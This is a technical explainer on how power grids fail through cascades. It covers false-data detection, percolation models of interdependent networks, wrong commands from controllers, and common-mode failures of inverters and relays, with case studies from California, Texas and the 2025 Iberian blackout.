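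Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, trained a neural network to detect false data and chose the sensor locations together. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged 93% across seven test systems with up to 200 buses. The abstract gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.3%, but the main text gives 2%.

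If the detector checked the grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would mean about one false alarm a day, and a rate of 2% nearly six. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false at either rate, and control room operators might learn to ignore the alarms.

### The same mistake without an attacker

Meters also fail by themselves, and the residual test was designed partly to catch such failures. It usually does, because a random fault is unlikely to produce readings that agree with one another. Jafari (2021), in *Impact-Based Analytics of Cascaded False Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids*, similarly found in simulations of a 9-bus grid that random false data was unlikely to make the grid unstable, whereas an attacker who knew the grid could do so even with access to only some measurements.

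However, the test needs redundant readings. If the B–C meter in the three-line example stops reporting, two readings remain for two unknowns. Some state will fit any pair of readings perfectly, so the residual is always zero and the test would miss a faulty A–C meter. One silent meter can therefore let another meter's error mislead the control centre. A duplicate reading doesn't help if it shares the original's fault, as TenneT's backup reading did.

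Correct readings can also produce a false estimate if the model of the grid is out of date. Li and colleagues use a three-bus grid to show that opening a line changes which readings are consistent. Suppose the B–C line has opened, but the control centre's model still includes it. The true flows are 10 MW from A to B, 70 MW from A to C and zero from B to C. The old model's best fit is 30, 50 and 20 MW respectively, so it understates the A–C flow by 20 MW. The residual is large enough to raise the alarm, but operators who looked for a faulty meter wouldn't find one.

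A wrong forecast can cause the same mistake, because the dispatch program uses forecasts to plan for demand that no meter has measured yet. If the forecast for the town is 105 MW and the true demand is 120 MW, the line carries 115 MW. But the line's meter still works, so the overload appears on the screen within seconds and the control centre can raise the local plant's output again before the line trips. A learned controller could make a similar mistake with accurate data that differ from its training data.

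## Do coordinated wrong commands act like a targeted attack in percolation theory?

Coordinated wrong commands act only partly like a targeted attack. Percolation theory studies how a network breaks apart as nodes are removed, so it can describe wrong commands that switch equipment off. Those commands resemble a targeted attack if they fall mostly on important equipment, which can happen without an attacker. Unlike in a standard attack, controllers that fail during the cascade may send wrong commands of their own, causing further damage. Percolation theory cannot represent the many harmful commands that switch nothing off.

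### Random and targeted removal

The model by Buldyrev and colleagues begins by removing nodes at random, as unrelated equipment faults would. A targeted attack tends to remove the nodes with the most links first. Localised removal disables a node and the nodes around it together, as a storm would.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, put random and targeted removal into one formula. The probability that the next node to fail is node $i$, which has $k_i$ links, is

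$$W_\alpha(k_i) = \frac{k_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j k_j^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0, every node is equally likely to fail. With α = 1, a node with ten links is ten times as likely to fail as a node with one. A negative α describes a network whose owners protect the hubs, so that poorly connected nodes fail first. Huang and colleagues solved the model by replacing the attacked network with a different random network, chosen so that random removal leaves it in the same condition as the original after targeted removal. The known equations for random removal then apply.

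Their main result is that protecting hubs helps much less in coupled networks than in a single one. In a single network with a few large hubs, protecting them lets a giant component survive almost any loss. A coupled pair of such networks, with four links per node, collapses once about 54% of the nodes in the attacked network are gone, even if nodes fail strictly in order from least to most connected. As with random failures, a hub can fail when its poorly connected partner does.

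Targeting matters less in networks without hubs. For two random networks with k = 4, the method gives a percolation threshold of 0.682 when α = 1, compared with 0.614 for random removal, so the pair collapses after losing 32% of the nodes in one network instead of 39%. For attacks on both networks at once, the published threshold formula is $k p_c^2 f_c = 2.4554$, with $f_c = 1 + \ln(p_c)/k$, but its derivation gives $f_c^2$ in place of $f_c$. With that correction and k = 4, targeting reduces the loss that causes collapse from 21.7% of each network to 17.6%.

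Targets can also be ranked by whether they depend on a partner, rather than by their number of links. *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (2019) examined networks in which only some nodes have such a dependency. Over a wide range of coupling, an attack that avoided the dependent nodes could do more damage than one that concentrated on them. This is because dependencies play a role throughout the cascade, and those that the attack spares can presumably still spread damage later.

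Kang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Different Coupling Modes on the Robustness of Smart Grid*, used a 118-bus grid and a model of the Italian grid to study which communication nodes should control which power nodes. Under targeted attack, the system was most robust when less important communication nodes controlled the important power nodes, and important power nodes supplied electricity to the important communication nodes. A single coordinator for the whole grid is close to the opposite of the first recommendation, because every important power node then depends on the most important communication node.

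### Failures in one region

The random networks in these models have no geography. In *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011) point out that their equations don't cover networks laid out in space, where collapse is generally not abrupt. Power-flow simulations are a better guide to regional failures.

Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, studied the Polish grid and an artificial 10,000-bus grid with the geography of the western United States. They looked for pairs and triples of lines or transformers whose simultaneous loss would start a cascade and cut at least 5% of the load. They then compared independent outages with outages that tend to occur near one another. The correlation was at most 0.15 and decreased with distance.

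Even this modest clustering multiplied the risk (probability times blackout size) by 1.5 to 5.8 on the Polish grid and by 1.3 to about 4.5 on the western grid. Part of the increase occurs because the members of dangerous pairs lie much closer together than those of harmless pairs. The median distance was 76 km on the Polish grid, but this figure is rough because Clarfeld and colleagues had to infer a map from the wiring.

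Clustering also increased the share of the Polish risk that came from triples, from less than 1% with independent outages to about 9% with the strongest clustering. The share rose because triples became more likely; the blackouts they caused were no larger than those from pairs.

### Which kind of removal does a misoperating coordinator resemble?

Whether coordinated wrong commands act like a targeted attack depends on where the coordinator's errors come from. If occasional commands go wrong for unrelated reasons, the effect is close to random removal. If the coordinator has bad data about one area, its errors will probably be localised. TenneT's frozen reading is a partial example of localised errors. The reading concerned one border, and the wrong orders went to generators in one operator's region, but frequency fell across the whole continent.

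Wrong commands from a program that searches for the cheapest plan can come closer to a targeted attack. The program uses cheap power until some line reaches its limit, so an error in the data is most likely to do harm on a line that is already heavily used. In the earlier example, the 100 MW line was overloaded although nobody had chosen it as a target. Chu and colleagues' results for the Texas model weaken the comparison, because in an N-1 secure grid such errors seldom caused an overload without a further outage.

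Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, measured how much the choice of nodes matters when power flows obey physical laws. They simulated 40 control areas of the eastern US grid and a 300-bus test grid. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

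A coordinator that wrongly disconnected the busiest nodes would therefore do 3.6 times as much damage as one that disconnected the same number at random. The damage from an AI coordinator could fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how systematic its errors are.

### If failed controllers disable other nodes

In the attacks described so far, someone removes nodes at the start, and after that a failed node harms only the nodes that depend on it. The following illustration, which is not a published result, adds one rule to the model by Buldyrev and colleagues. Each controller that fails also disables, on average, m power nodes chosen at random from the whole grid.

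Son and colleagues found a quick way to derive equations of this kind. It ignores the order of the failures and asks what must be true of a node that still works at the end. Here a working node must meet three conditions:

1. It escaped the initial removal, which has probability p.
2. It has a link to the surviving component in each network, which has probability $(1 - e^{-kP})^2$.
3. No failed controller has disabled it.

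For the third condition, a fraction 1 − P of the controllers has failed by the end, so the average node has received m(1 − P) wrong commands. If the commands land independently, the number that reach any one node follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of receiving none is $e^{-m(1-P)}$. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

$$P = p\,e^{-m(1-P)}\,(1 - e^{-kP})^2$$

To find the threshold, rearrange this as

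$$p = \frac{P\,e^{m(1-P)}}{(1 - e^{-kP})^2}$$

and look for the value of P that makes the right-hand side smallest. For k = 4 the results are:

| m | Threshold p | Initial loss that causes collapse | Share still working at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.614 | 38.6% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 27.5% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.848 | 15.2% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 0.973 | 2.7% | 50% |
| 0.81 | 1 | None needed | 54% |

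If half of the failed controllers each disable one random node (m = 0.5), the system can survive less than half the initial loss it could survive with silent failures. Losses that don't cause a collapse also do more damage. After an initial loss of 10%, 84% of the nodes keep working if failed controllers are silent, but only 64% if m = 0.5.

When the initial attack favoured well-connected nodes (α = 1), the threshold rose only to 0.682. In a network without hubs, wrong commands that hit random nodes throughout the cascade can therefore do more damage than such an attack, although the gap would narrow if the attack targeted well-connected nodes more strictly.

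When m is above about 0.81, even an undamaged system collapses. This is partly an artefact of random networks. With k = 4, about 4% of the nodes lie outside the surviving component before any are removed, and the equation counts their controllers as failed and therefore harmful. Engineers don't build grids with stranded substations, so in a real grid no cascade would start until a controller failed. Wrong commands alone could then sustain a cascade if each failed controller disabled at least one more working node, which requires an m of about 1.

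The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that controllers fail independently and hit unrelated targets, which suits a grid with many separate controllers. A single coordinator for the whole grid sends its wrong commands together and for the same reason, so there are not many controllers to average over. If the coordinator disabled a fixed share of the power nodes at the outset and then did nothing more, this would amount to a larger initial removal. With k = 4 and no other damage, it would have to disable 38.6% of the nodes at random to bring down the pair of networks.

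The equation also treats every failed controller as potentially harmful, but one without power can't send commands, so the value of m has to allow for this. If a fifth of the failed controllers still have power, and each of those disables 2.5 nodes, then m is 0.5.

### The connection with dependency links

A node that receives a wrong command from a failed controller fails when the controller does, so the command is equivalent to a dependency on that controller. Physicists call this a dependency link, to distinguish it from the connectivity links that hold a network together. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (2010) modeled a network with both kinds of link. The network collapsed abruptly at a critical fraction of failed nodes when it had many dependency links, but fell apart gradually when it had few.

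Bashan, Parshani and Havlin (2011), in *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links*, extended this from pairs to larger groups in which one member's failure takes down all the others. For a random network divided into groups of s nodes, the fraction still working is

$$P = \left[\,p\,(1 - e^{-kP})\right]^s$$

With s = 1, this is the equation for an ordinary single network. With k = 4, the network collapses after randomly losing 22% of its nodes if they depend on each other in pairs, 8% if in groups of three, and less than 1% if in groups of five. If they depend on each other in groups of six, any failure brings the network down. Bashan and colleagues found that, for a given average group size, a network whose groups vary in size is more robust than one whose groups are all the same size.

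When the number of nodes that depend on a given node follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, their result contains nearly the same exponential factor as the extension:

$$P = p f\,e^{-\lambda(1 - pf)}, \qquad f = 1 - e^{-kP}$$

The exponent has 1 − pf where the extension has 1 − P. In a dependency group, failure is mutual and spreads beyond the group only by disconnecting other nodes. Wrong commands act in one direction and can form chains, in which the first controller disables a second node, whose controller then disables a third. Son and colleagues warn that, for this reason, one-way dependencies need their own derivation.

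Chains of one-way commands do more damage than mutual groups. In a single random network with k = 4, a 20% initial loss and λ = m = 0.5, 59% of the nodes keep working under one-way commands, compared with 65% under mutual groups. Both have the same threshold, $e^{0.5}/4 \approx 0.41$, because nearly every node has failed close to it under either rule.

### Models in which working nodes do the harm

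Other percolation models include antagonistic interactions, in which nodes actively harm their partners. Some of the results look reassuring, but the harm in these models comes from functioning nodes.

In *Percolation on interacting, antagonistic networks*, Zhao and Bianconi (2012) studied two networks in which a node that works in one can't work in the other. If both are random networks without large hubs, only one survives. Over a wide range of link densities, either network can survive, depending on which was dominant before. Two networks with large hubs can both survive, because a hub in one is unlikely to be a hub in the other.

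A later study, *Percolation on interdependent networks with a fraction of antagonistic interactions* by Zhao and Bianconi (2013), made some pairs of nodes antagonistic and left the rest interdependent. More than two-thirds of the pairs had to be antagonistic before the range of link densities at which both networks could work shrank greatly. Zhao and Bianconi conclude that interdependent networks are robust to antagonistic interactions.

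Of these models, the one in *Percolation on Networks with Antagonistic and Dependent Interactions* (Kotnis and Kuri, 2015) is the closest to a power grid. It represents infected computers attacking power stations. Each infected computer disables one power node for as long as the computer stays connected. The computers' links need electricity from the power nodes, so a successful attack disconnects some of the attackers, and some power nodes then recover.

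Suppose both networks are random with k = 4, 60% of the computers are infected, and 70% of the computer links depend on the power network. The working share of the power network first drops to 27% under Kotnis and Kuri's equations. It then rises to 43% as attackers lose their connections, falls to 36% as some regain them, and settles at about 38%. With stronger coupling, it can keep oscillating. They found no abrupt collapse, and the power network did better than an isolated one under the same attack.

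These results differ from the extension because the feedback runs in the opposite direction. When working nodes do the harm, damage leaves fewer of them and the process limits itself, whereas in the extension damage increases the number of harmful controllers and the process accelerates.

A misoperating controller is by definition still running, so in that respect Kotnis and Kuri's model is the more realistic one. But in their model the set of infected computers doesn't change after the start, while a real cascade can create new misoperating controllers by destroying the measurements they rely on. In a fuller model, damage would first make more controllers misoperate and later silence them as they lost electricity, though backup batteries would delay the silencing. Even in the self-limiting model, the attack in the example above leaves more than 60% of the power network out of action.

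### Hubs that fail but stay connected

Cachero (2026), in *Compounding Vulnerability*, made a comparison similar to the one between silent and misoperating controllers, using the same hubs in the same network. The network had 2,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links. A node failed when at least 22% of its neighbours had failed, so a node with five or more links could withstand the failure of one neighbour, and hubs acted as barriers to the cascade.

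Each run started with the failure of one random node. With normal hubs, the cascade reached 0.3% of the network on average. When Cachero deleted the best-connected tenth of the nodes, it reached 18.7%. When those nodes stayed in place but failed as soon as any one neighbour did, it reached 95%. Deleting a hub removes a barrier to the cascade but also removes links through which failures could spread, while a hub that stays connected and fails easily keeps those links available.

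The fivefold difference shouldn't be applied to power grids. A vulnerable hub in this model passes on trouble but sends no harmful commands of its own. Deleting hubs made large cascades possible only when a node's trigger level was between about 20% and 25%, and only in networks with strong hubs.

### What node removal leaves out

A wrong command can do harm without removing any part of the network. It can reconnect a large block of customers while generation is short, or close a breaker onto a line that still has a fault. It can also move generation from one power station to another, as in the example of the 100 MW line. A percolation model would show an intact network in all three cases, at least until a relay reacted.

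In the standard percolation models, removing another node never reduces the damage, and the final state depends only on which nodes were removed, not on the order. Neither rule holds for a real grid. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, found that adding an outage to a dangerous combination sometimes made the blackout smaller. In Semertzis's simulations, the damage from false commands at some substations depended on their order. The percolation models also don't represent time, so commands sent together have the same effect as commands sent an hour apart, even if operators would have had time to intervene.

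The giant component is a doubtful measure too. Kang and colleagues point out that a small fragment of a grid can keep working if it contains both generators and customers, so their model counts only isolated nodes as failed. Percolation may therefore exaggerate the damage from a split in the grid while leaving out the overloads that caused it.

Hines and colleagues tested how well purely topological measures predict blackouts. Many topological models pass a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, but in a real grid one of those neighbours may end up with no flow. For each simulated failure, Hines and colleagues compared the size of the blackout with the loss of connectivity, defined as the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The correlation was 0.48 over all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than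 10% caused very large blackouts.

The choice of measure even changed which attack looked worst. Attacks on the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths looked worst by average distance between nodes, attacks on the nodes with the most links looked worst by connectivity, and attacks on the nodes carrying the most power looked worst by blackout size. By all three measures, a well-aimed attack did more harm than random failure. That general conclusion probably holds for real grids, but a number such as 0.848 is not a prediction for any of them.

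### How rare are the dangerous combinations?

In *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) asked which outages would start a large cascade in a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 branches (lines and transformers). They used DC power flow and counted a cascade as large if it cut at least 10% of the nodes off from the main grid. They first adjusted the model so that no single outage could cause a large cascade.

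Of the 4,191,960 possible pairs of branches, 336 were dangerous, or about one in 12,500. About one triple in 150,000 was dangerous without containing a dangerous pair. Eppstein and Hines found these combinations by first drawing random sets of 80 outages until one set caused a large cascade, which usually took at most a few tries. They then removed outages from that set at random, keeping each smaller set that still caused a large cascade.

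By these figures, ten random false trips would involve 45 pairs and 120 triples of branches, with roughly a 0.4% chance that at least one pair or triple is dangerous. For 30 branches, the chance is at most about 6%. A set of 80 contains 0.8 dangerous pairs and triples on average, as well as larger dangerous combinations, which fits how easily Eppstein and Hines found their starting sets. In this model, a coordinator that opened a few random lines would be unlikely to cause a large cascade, but one that opened dozens at once might well do so.

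A large cascade is much more likely if the errors favour certain branches. One branch appeared in 112 of the 336 dangerous pairs. If a coordinator wrongly opened that branch and one other at random, the chance of a large cascade would be 112 in 2,895, or about one in 26. That is roughly 480 times the chance for two random branches. A repeated error in the data for that part of the grid would be enough to make a coordinator favour this branch without deliberately targeting it.

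The count depends on the definition of a dangerous pair. Rezaei and colleagues found 540 such pairs in a similar model of the same grid, but they counted pairs whose cascades cut at least 5% of the load and used somewhat different line limits. The risk was still concentrated on a few branches, and halving the outage probability of three lines reduced the risk of large cascades by 33%.

Further wrong commands would seldom cancel the harm. According to Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, most larger sets of outages that contain a dangerous combination also start a cascade. But Eppstein and Hines assumed that all the outages happen at once, and did not test how many harmless combinations become dangerous in a particular order, or how many dangerous ones become harmless. The true odds for a coordinator that sends its commands one after another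 could therefore be higher or lower.

Blocking wrong commands only on heavily loaded lines would not be enough either, because it could still let through one of the openings needed to complete a dangerous combination. In the same simulations, 12% of the dangerous pairs and 49% of the dangerous triples included a branch that was carrying less than 50 MW before the outage.

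## What happens when many inverters or relays share the same wrong setting?

Devices that share a wrong setting can all fail at once and remove more power than the grid holds in reserve. This is common-mode failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a design, setting or input. The best-documented cases involve inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. In California in 2016 and in Texas in 2021, a short circuit lasting about a twentieth of a second caused the grid to lose more than 1,000 MW of solar generation.

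An inverter that shuts down without good reason has misoperated, even though it looks silent from the outside, because its controls commanded a shutdown that was wrong for the actual state of the grid. Inverters with the same wrong setting can shut down together even if they are hundreds of miles apart, so the pattern matches neither the random nor the regional removal of nodes in percolation models.

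### The same average loss, a different worst case

Suppose a region has 1,000 solar inverters of 1 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly shutting down when a short circuit occurs on the grid. If they fail independently, the average loss and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) are

$$np = 10\text{ MW}, \qquad \sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx 3.1\text{ MW}$$

where $n$ is the number of inverters and $p$ is the chance that each one fails. More than nine short circuits in ten cost between 5 and 15 MW. A loss of 30 MW or more happens about once in 5 million short circuits.

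Now suppose all 1,000 inverters share one faulty setting, and 1% of short circuits trigger it. The average loss is still 10 MW, but one short circuit in 100 causes a loss of 1,000 MW and the rest cause none. A grid with 500 MW in reserve would easily cover the independent failures, but with the shared setting it would run short once in every 100 short circuits.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two inverters (0 for independent, 1 for fully shared), the standard deviation becomes

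$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

A correlation of only 0.01 between inverters raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4 MW, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 31.6 MW. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by watching two inverters, but it matters across 1,000 inverters because they form almost 500,000 pairs.

### The Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits. Relays cleared the most damaging one in 42 milliseconds. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the grid then lost 1,178 MW of solar generation, although the short circuit had not cut off any solar plant.

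About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that had calculated a frequency below 57 hertz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867. An inverter finds the frequency by tracking the wave of the grid's voltage with a control called a phase-locked loop. A short circuit can make that wave jump forwards or backwards, and over a short measurement a jump looks like a change of speed. If the wave shifts by $\Delta\varphi$ degrees during a measurement lasting $T$ seconds, the apparent change in frequency is roughly

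$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360\,T}$$

A phase shift of 11 degrees over 10 milliseconds looks like a frequency change of 3 hertz, enough to turn a reading of 60 hertz into 57. The inverters were set to shut down within 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or below, which was too little time to detect that the reading was false.

Another 450 MW or so was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal. Most inverters installed at the time did this whenever the voltage was more than 10% away from nominal. These inverters had measured the voltage correctly, but their settings were bad for the grid. They took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying a further 100 MW tripped on excess internal current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

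The inverters that tripped on frequency were set according to the same misread rule. A table in a NERC standard listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 hertz or less in the western grid. According to NERC's report, a generator may disconnect beyond this point to protect itself, but many manufacturers thought it had to. When manufacturers replayed recordings of the short circuit into their inverters, one model calculated the false low frequency. The overall loss was not limited to that model, though, as NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers.

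The manufacturer of that model and California's grid operator agreed on a delay of five seconds, about 120 times as long as the short circuit, before a low-frequency trip. Momentary cessation was harder to fix. At least one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. NERC therefore recommended that inverters that do pause return to full output within five seconds.

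That recommendation came from simulations in which one short circuit lowered the voltage at 7,200 MW of inverters, six times the loss in the fire. The investigators concluded that the western grid would avoid automatic load shedding if those inverters recovered within five seconds. The report lists 11 short circuits between August 2016 and May 2017 that made solar plants cut their output.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

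On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester, a device that limits voltage spikes, failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas. Relays cleared the resulting short circuit in 50 milliseconds. The station itself lost 192 MW. Solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, about a quarter of the state's solar output at that moment. NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), written with the regional body that oversees reliability in Texas, traces the loss to several kinds of control:

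| What the controls detected | Response | Solar output lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in the voltage wave | Inverters shut down | 389 |
| A voltage spike at the inverter | Inverters shut down | 269 |
| Low voltage | Inverters paused, then a plant controller slowed their return | 153 |
| A voltage spike on the plant's internal lines | Relays disconnected those lines | 147 |
| Low frequency, probably measured wrongly | Inverters shut down | 48 |
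| Low frequency on one internal line | A relay with no time delay disconnected it | 21 |
| Unknown or not analysed | Various | 85 |

The largest item came from a function in one manufacturer's inverters that shut them down when the voltage wave shifted by about ten degrees. The manufacturer told investigators that the inverters' other protection was enough to prevent damage, so the function caused unnecessary shutdowns. At the plant where relays disconnected the internal lines, the owner could not say what equipment the relays' voltage setting protected.

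The low-voltage item involved two controllers, each following its own program. The inverters paused during the short circuit and should then have recovered quickly, but the controller for the whole plant slowed them down by applying a limit meant for ordinary changes in output.

Frequency fell to about 59.8 hertz and the grid recovered, but few owners corrected their plants' settings. The manufacturer had begun shipping new inverters with the ten-degree function switched off, but removed it from existing ones only if the owner asked. Most owners told investigators they planned no changes, and several said their equipment had "operated as designed". Auditors had checked documents showing that the settings met NERC's standard, but had not checked how the plants behaved during a fault.

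In a similar event in 2022, a fault led to the loss of an estimated 1,709 MW of solar generation at 14 sites, according to *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022), a presentation by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. Nine of those sites had also lost output in 2021, and investigators had already identified eight of the nine. Gas-fired units lost output too, so the solar settings were not the only problem. NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report* describes another widespread loss of solar generation, in Utah in April 2023.

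The federal energy regulator, FERC, has since approved a NERC standard, PRC-029-1, that requires inverters to stay connected through ordinary disturbances. It is closer to what the Odessa investigators wanted because it covers performance, whereas the old standard covered protection settings.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade of generator disconnections caused by high voltage, the first such cascade in Europe. More than 50 million people lost electricity, in some parts of Spain for up to 16 hours. Some equipment acted wrongly, and other equipment failed to act.

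Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers nearby voltage, and equipment that produces reactive power raises it. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when less power is flowing.

Most wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbs 0.2 megavars of reactive power per megawatt of output, a 500 MW drop in output also removes 100 megavars of absorption. The voltage then rises, although nothing at the plant has broken. EPRI's *Iberian Blackout* (2025), a presentation by a US research institute, says that Spain had for many years required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability.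 The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025.

The sequence of events comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a detailed account of the report. In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose quickly.

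At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed by 928 MW in several provinces over the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage further, so more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the power systems of Spain and Portugal were collapsing.

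| Acted wrongly | Failed to act | Worked as designed, but did not stop the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood | Renewable plants did not adjust reactive power when the voltage rose | Automatic load shedding disconnected customers |
| Some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass | Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power target less than 75% of the time | Operators' measures against the swings worked, but raised the voltage |
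| | Much of the equipment for absorbing reactive power was not connected | The direct-current link to France kept exporting power |

The unconnected equipment in the second column consisted of shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity in Spain was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings lowered the voltage. Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the separation from France, too little time to connect the rest.

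Failure to act seems to have been the deeper problem. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Greater inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon. The wrong disconnections then helped the collapse spread.

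The earlier argument that silence is usually mild depends on the silence ending before the grid needs the controller. In Spain, the missing response to voltage lasted for years, and it was a common-mode failure because most renewable plants followed the same rule. A plant running at a fixed power factor also raises the voltage whenever it cuts its output, because it then absorbs less reactive power.

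The number of wrong disconnections is uncertain. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so a plant with a correct setting could still disconnect just above the permitted voltage. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later disconnections.

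Load shedding corrects a shortage of generation. Here the frequency fell because high voltage had disconnected generators, and disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors and defence plans that can detect fast voltage changes. It also wanted plants to control voltage actively and grid operators to check their protection settings.

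### Hidden failures in protection relays

A relay can have a wrong setting for years without any sign of trouble. A hidden failure is a defect that has no effect until a nearby event causes the relay to trip equipment that should have stayed in service. The switched-off blocking transmitter in NERC's example was a hidden failure.

Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading Dynamics and Mitigation Assessment in Power System Disturbances via a Hidden Failure Model*, built a cascade model around these defects. It works as follows:

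1. One line trips, and the model recalculates the flows with DC power flow.
2. Every line that shares an end point with the tripped line is now exposed, which means that its relay may trip it wrongly.
3. If the flow on an exposed line is within its limit, the chance of a wrong trip is small and fixed. Above the limit it rises steadily, reaching certainty at 1.4 times the limit.
4. Each new trip exposes more lines, and an optimisation program sheds load where the remaining lines can't carry the power.

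The simulations used a 179-bus version of the western US grid and a 118-bus test grid, and varied the loading, the reserves, the control strategy and the chance of a hidden failure. Very large blackouts were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Heavier loading and a higher chance of hidden failure made them more likely. In this model a relay does harm by acting, whereas in most of the cascade models described earlier a failed controller does harm only by not acting.

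The model treats the relays as independent, but relays that share a wrong setting can all trip together. Suppose six lines are exposed, all within their limits, and each relay independently has a 1% chance of a wrong trip. The chance that at least one line trips is 5.9%, and the chance that three or more trip is about 1 in 51,000. If all six relays instead share one setting that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of any wrong trip falls to 1%, but a wrong setting trips all six lines. Losing three or more lines is then about 500 times as likely as with independent relays.

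### How often do relays fail by acting?

North American utilities report relay misoperations to NERC's regional bodies, which divide the number of misoperations by the number of times relays operated. NERC defines misoperations broadly, so the count also includes relays that failed to trip.

| Region and period | Misoperation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 2024 | 4.55% | WECC |
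| Western North America, last quarter of 2025 | 4.3% | WECC |
| ReliabilityFirst's region, in the eastern US, 2024 | 7.22% (133 of 1,843 operations) | Teafatiller |
| Midwest Reliability Organization's region, 2024 | Nearly 6% | Bernhagen |

The 2024 rates come from WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. In these regions, between one in 22 and one in 14 operations were misoperations. The western rate for 2024 was the lowest in five years, and the midwestern rate was the lowest in six.

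Unnecessary trips make up most of the total, as the earlier figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed. The western data for the last quarter of 2025 include up to 47 unnecessary trips, or nearly eight for each of the six failures to trip and slow trips. WECC says six was more than in a typical quarter, so the usual ratio may be higher.

Relays trip wrongly more often than they fail to trip, partly because a single short circuit requires only a few relays to trip but gives many others nearby a chance to trip wrongly. Designers also have reason to prefer wrong trips, since a failure to trip is usually worse. The data are good evidence that protection usually fails by acting when it shouldn't, but they don't show that other controllers would fail in the same proportion.

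Incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in the west in 2024, more than any other cause, while relays that broke down caused 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, incorrect settings caused 17 of the 53 misoperations. This cause matters most for common-mode failure because an engineer can copy a wrong setting into many relays, while a worn part normally fails alone. The published rates don't show how many of the wrong settings were copies.

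Official misoperation statistics also omit much of what happened in California and Texas. In 2021, NERC and Texas RE pointed out that no standard required solar plants to report unexpected shutdowns the way utilities report relay misoperations. A loss of 1,112 MW could therefore leave the misoperation rate almost unchanged.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Customers' equipment can fail in the same way. In 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected from a US grid at once after a transmission line fault, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. The data centres had backup power, so their computers could keep running, but the grid suddenly had surplus power comparable to the output of a large nuclear power station.

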